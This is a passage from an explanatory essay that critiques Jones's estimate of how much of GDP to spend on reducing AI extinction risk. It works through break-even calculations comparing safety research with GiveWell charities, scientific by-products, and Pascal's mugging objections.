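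Jones has since drawn more modest conclusions in public. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that this was far above present spending.

### A problem with the percentages

The main result is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 a person and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, roughly a quarter of the cost.

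The cause seems to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he calculates what people give up. If so, the percentages in the table are much too high. With all ten years of spending counted as a cost, even the first dollar in the main case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

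This doesn't refute the case for spending. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At 5%, with nothing else changed, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. Early spending may also work much better than the model assumes, since researchers can try the most promising ideas first. The simple $100,000 calculation doesn't have the mismatch, but it assumes the money removes the entire risk.

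### Mitigation of every kind

Jones's estimate covers everything a society might do about the danger. In his slides he mentions slowing AI down, concentrating on narrow systems such as those for medical research, and taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Much of the cost of a slowdown would be lost output, as in the pandemic, rather than money paid out by a funder.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about the paper, overlooks this. It treats his figure as the amount America should spend on AI safety and concludes that the field needs over a thousand times more money (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). But if 600 technical researchers had to spend $310 billion a year, each would have to spend more than $500 million.

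Jones also assumes that spending works. His figures for effectiveness are guesses, and the simulations only vary them. Lashkari raises the same difficulty. Covid was killing identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were fairly clear, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the investment would be. He also doubts the surveyed probabilities, which may reflect overconfidence or the wording of the questions. He adds that people will learn more about the danger as AI develops, but in the model they choose only once. This favours Bouchard's advice to wait, at least where waiting would still leave enough time for the research. Lashkari still admires the paper for taking on an important question despite the lack of good data.

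### How much would $1 billion have to achieve?

A break-even calculation gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost of the research. It doesn't require an estimate of how well the research works, and readers can judge whether the work is likely to achieve that reduction. The two calculations below are illustrations.

The first counts only Americans. There are about 340 million of them, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. A billion dollars pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by

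$1 billion / $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.0000003,

or 3 in 10 million. This sounds easy, but in Jones's main case the first billion dollars lowers the risk by only about 1.2 in 10 million, which is why it failed to pay above.

The second sum asks whether the money could do more good elsewhere. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) recommends four programmes, including malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, that save a life for an estimated $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To save as many on average out of eight billion, safety research must lower the chance of everyone's death by

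200,000 / 8 billion = 1 in 40,000.

GiveWell's range of costs would put this between 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 44,000. GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough", and each life would probably cost more to save if the programmes suddenly received an extra billion. But the malaria and vitamin programmes mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so counting years of life would make the comparison less favourable to safety research.

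The second test is about 85 times stricter than the first. An American agency will pay $10 million to save one life, and a good charity can save 2,000 lives for the same money. Counting the benefit to people outside America makes up only part of the difference. So safety research could be a sensible use of American taxes and still do less good than spending the money on malaria nets. People who disagree about whether the research is wasteful may be applying different tests.

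### If the research is probably irrelevant

If today's research has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of applying to the system that turns out to be dangerous, it must do 1,000 times as much good if it does apply to justify the same spending as research that is certain to apply.

| Chance that the research is relevant | Reduction needed to be worth $1 billion to Americans | Reduction needed to match the charity |
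|---|---|---|
| Certain | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 40 |

If the total risk is 1%, a reduction of 3 in 10,000 removes about 3% of it. That is a large effect to expect from $1 billion, but not an absurd one. A reduction of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, is more than the whole risk, so even research that removed all the danger would do less good than the charity. If the risk were 5%, the research would have to remove half of it to match the charity.

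The second test therefore depends far more on whether findings carry over to stronger systems than on small differences in cost. Given the record so far, a one-in-a-thousand chance looks too pessimistic for research on learning from a score, but it may be about right for theories that assume a particular kind of machine mind.

### What by-products add

If $1 billion of safety research also produces $400 million worth of useful science, its net cost is $600 million, and the reduction in extinction risk required by the first test falls by 40%, from about 3 in 10 million to 1.8 in 10 million. At most, the basic-science defence could show that the science is worth the full $1 billion, in which case the research would pay for itself even if it had no effect on extinction risk.

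By-products matter much less in the comparison with the charity. At $10 million a life, science worth $400 million to Americans has the same value as 40 lives, while the charity would have saved 200,000. The science would make a real difference to this comparison only if it helped very poor people, for instance through cheaper medicines.

The $400 million is only an example. Nobody has estimated the value of the whole field's by-products after subtracting what others would soon have found and any harm from faster AI progress.

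### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

A common objection is that multiplying a very small chance by an enormous loss could justify almost any project. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a huge reward the next day if he hands over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of it is worth more than the wallet.

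Some arguments for AI safety do look like this. Suppose ten quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. If their lives count, safety research would match the charity by lowering the risk by 2 in 100 billion for each $1 billion spent. Nobody could tell whether research had lowered the risk by that much or not at all.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley accept part of the objection. They argue that this kind of reasoning about the far future goes too far, because it would require humanity to reduce the risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments can't use it as a guide. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The break-even sums above likewise leave out future people, which limits how much spending a tiny probability can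 justify. With eight billion lives valued at $5,000 each, a one in a trillion chance of saving everyone is worth $40.

Defenders also say that the danger isn't tiny. A 1% chance of extinction is higher than the chance that a typical house burns down this year, and people insure their houses. But the size of the danger and the effect of the research are separate questions. The risk could be 5%, and a particular project might still barely change it.

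A better reply is that people routinely and sensibly act on tiny chances. A driver might have a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on a ten-mile trip, which is smaller than the first break-even figure, yet she puts on her seat belt. If she ignored every chance that small, she would never wear it, and over 50,000 such trips the risk would add up to about 1 in 200. Similarly, a safety project can be worth its cost as a small part of a large effort.

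The driver knows from crash records that seat belts save lives, but the funder has no record showing that $1 billion of safety research lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in 10 million. If Nielsen is right that alignment research speeds up dangerous technology, the research might even raise that chance. Someone who thought the research equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount would value its effect on extinction at zero, however many lives were at stake.

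Lashkari suggests that one way to handle unknown odds is to plan for the worst plausible probability. A funder who assumes the worst about the danger will want to spend more on research, but if she also assumes the worst about the research's chance of success, she won't fund it.
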